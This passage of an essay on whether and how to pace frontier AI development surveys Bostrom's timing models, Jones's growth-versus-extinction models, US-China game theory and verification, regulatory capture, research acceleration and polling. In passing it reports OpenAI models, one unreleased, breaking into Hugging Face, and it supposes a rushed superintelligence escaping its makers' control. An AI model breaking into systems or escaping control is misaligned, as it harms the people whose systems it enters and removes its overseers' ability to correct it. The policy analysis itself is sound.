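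He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives people longer lives on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

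which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

That figure is easy to misuse. It applies only if the alternative is to give up superintelligence forever, which hardly anybody proposes, and it measures only average life expectancy. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies has the same effect on that average as a certainty that 97 percent of people die. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

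His next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. It gives these results:

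| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are mostly short, because a short wait is enough when safety research moves quickly and waiting achieves little when research moves very slowly. If a 50 percent risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the best choice under the formula would be to launch at once. But in nearly all the cases in the table, some delay is best even under a model that leaves out future generations.

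Bostrom also expects safety research to go much faster once scientists have the finished system to study. He therefore advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before using it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would be hard to do without monitoring, because somebody has to know when a developer has reached that point. His advice also assumes that a system is fairly safe until its developers deploy it, but one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research system.

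Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. A brief moratorium could also become permanent. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

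Some readers were unconvinced by that disclaimer. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy in favour of speed and forget the many moral and practical problems that the calculation sets aside. Bostrom replied that he did not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view, but wanted to work out its implications because it might be part of a better view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 and hoped to reach 65, called the position abhorrent, even though Bostrom's argument implies that older people should generally be keener to hurry.

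Delay could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that superintelligence could protect humanity from threats such as engineered diseases. If those threats had a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to compensate. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if not.

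### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers whether faster growth could justify a risk of extinction. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so starting to use AI is worthwhile. If the risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent and people should never start.

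How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a parameter called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

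Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble, taken when people first use the AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth adds surprisingly little when γ is 2 or 3. Comfortable people gain only a limited amount from more money, but a longer life keeps its value. So the case for taking large risks depends much more on medicine than on growth. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. If γ is 2 or 3, that risk would be far too high to accept for growth alone, but it might be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate.

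Even then, people would do better to reduce the risk first if they could. Jones's 2023 paper explicitly leaves out this possibility. Tom Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), added growth without AI and the option of pausing to improve safety. After Houlden corrected an error in the code, a pause was the best choice in some cases. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, thirty times the cost of the $10 billion monitoring programme imagined earlier.

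These models mostly leave out the immediate cost of slowing an industry with so many investors. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A sudden halt could therefore hurt people who have never used a chatbot, including pensioners. An agreement that companies knew about years in advance would probably do less damage, because investors could adjust gradually.

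### If China doesn't slow down

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Commenting on the July letter, the economist Christian Catalini had asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves.

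Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to slow down or race, and score the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The American score comes first:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, and the same is true for China. So both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by slowing down together. This supports Bessent's view that America shouldn't pause alone. But the letter's signers had already said that competition stops companies and countries from slowing down alone, which was why they asked for an international effort.

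Their answer to Bessent is that limits should be mutual and verified. Suppose each country would start racing again if it caught the other cheating, and inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheat in time. A country that cheats can then expect a score of

4 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 4 − 2q

which is less than 3 if q is above one half. On these invented scores, inspectors would need only a slightly better than even chance of success. If a country thought that winning the race was worth 10 points, they would need to catch cheats seven times out of eight. That would be much harder with the methods for checking hidden data centres that exist so far.

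The scores also depend on the assumption that the winner of the race can control what it has built. If a rushed superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, racing against a rival that had slowed down might be worth only 2 points. Neither country would then want to race unless it expected the other to. They would still need to reassure each other, but an agreement would be easier to keep. People who disagree about China therefore disagree partly about how dangerous AI is.

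Ball thinks an agreement could start with just the United States and China. Experts quoted in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) suggested something like nuclear arms control. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a more limited version, in which the two countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period if neither is ahead when dangerous systems are about to arrive. Inspectors might check that the biggest data centres were idle.

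China might refuse, or agree and then cheat, and nobody can rule this out in advance. But Chinese officials could just as easily make Bessent's argument about the United States. The argument is a good reason for either country not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify failing to find out whether the other would stop too. It is also a weak argument against domestic monitoring, since an American company can report its training runs in confidence without delaying any of them.

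### Barriers for rivals

Some people suspect that large AI companies want rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. Rules can put smaller companies at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. A $5 million bill for audits and paperwork is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. The revenue tests in state laws reduce this problem.

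O'Callahan (2026), one of the signers, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. He suspected that some critics preferred to imagine hidden motives because the alternative was frightening. His account is some evidence that the employees who signed were sincere, but their companies' lobbyists could still want something else.

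The lobbying record doesn't fit the suspicion very well either. Alex Bores, one of the legislators behind the September statement, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that wanted expensive rules to keep out competitors would presumably welcome such audits. OpenAI's lobbying does suggest that it supports regulation in general more than it supports some of the actual bills.

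Whether a rule protects established companies from competition also depends on its form. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a chosen level of capability are developed. Such a limit would restrict the leading companies first, and smaller ones could keep working until they caught up. But a licence that only established companies could get would protect them, as would a ban on open-weight models.

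Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler complaint about the signers: "It is their company. They could just stop." He has a point, since OpenAI did pause some of its work after the Hugging Face incident. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

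However, Bostrom puts the current leader's advantage at a few months. If the leader stopped for longer, another company would overtake it, and the world would have gained little time. The companies could agree to stop together, but Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted that this would raise antitrust issues, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The antitrust problem also affects the framework that the state legislators want and is a good reason for the federal government to be involved, but it doesn't excuse a company from using the months it has.

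### How much faster?

The July letter's argument depends on the possibility that automated research will greatly accelerate AI. If it doesn't, society may have time to adapt without a slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes much of the disagreement over pacing to different expectations about how fast AI will improve without intervention.

Experts disagree on this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, notes that some observers see AI's growing role in AI companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming. METR (2025) worked on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, partly to find out where they disagreed most. A sample of 18 is too small to settle much, though it can help researchers design better questions.

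The economist Benjamin Jones offers a way to think about the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he argues that the effect of AI on any field depends on what share of the research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold everything up. In a simple case where people and AI have to do every task one after another, the work speeds up by a factor of

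1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that AI takes over and k is how many times faster AI does it. If AI took over 26 percent of the work and did it instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times.

Sceptics can therefore be right that AI has not transformed the speed of research so far, but wrong about what happens when it takes over the last few tasks. Nobody knows how hard those tasks will be to automate. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Two days later it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, so it would be unwise to assume that AI will remain unable to do difficult research.

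This uncertainty is a good argument against slowing down today based on a forecast, but a weak argument against preparing. If the tools for an agreement take three years to develop and the acceleration comes in two, they will arrive too late. If the acceleration never comes, governments will have wasted some money on inspectors and devices. They might also be tempted to use the tools too early, which is one of Bostrom's worries about pauses.

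### Public opinion

Americans have generally told pollsters that they would like AI to develop more slowly. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in technology. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent wanted AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

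Two organisations with different aims got similar answers, which makes it less likely that the wording produced the result. But both polls came before the incidents of 2026, and respondents gave up nothing by saying they preferred slower AI. Neither question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment or a fall in the value of pensions.

The polls are also weak evidence of what people think about monitoring. Someone may want slower AI because of jobs, electricity bills or fake videos, and have no opinion about whether a company should report its training runs. Others may want AI to develop quickly and still want the government to know what companies are building. To measure support for monitoring, pollsters would have to ask about particular measures, such as a chip register, inspectors inside AI companies or interviews with researchers, and about who should be in charge of them.
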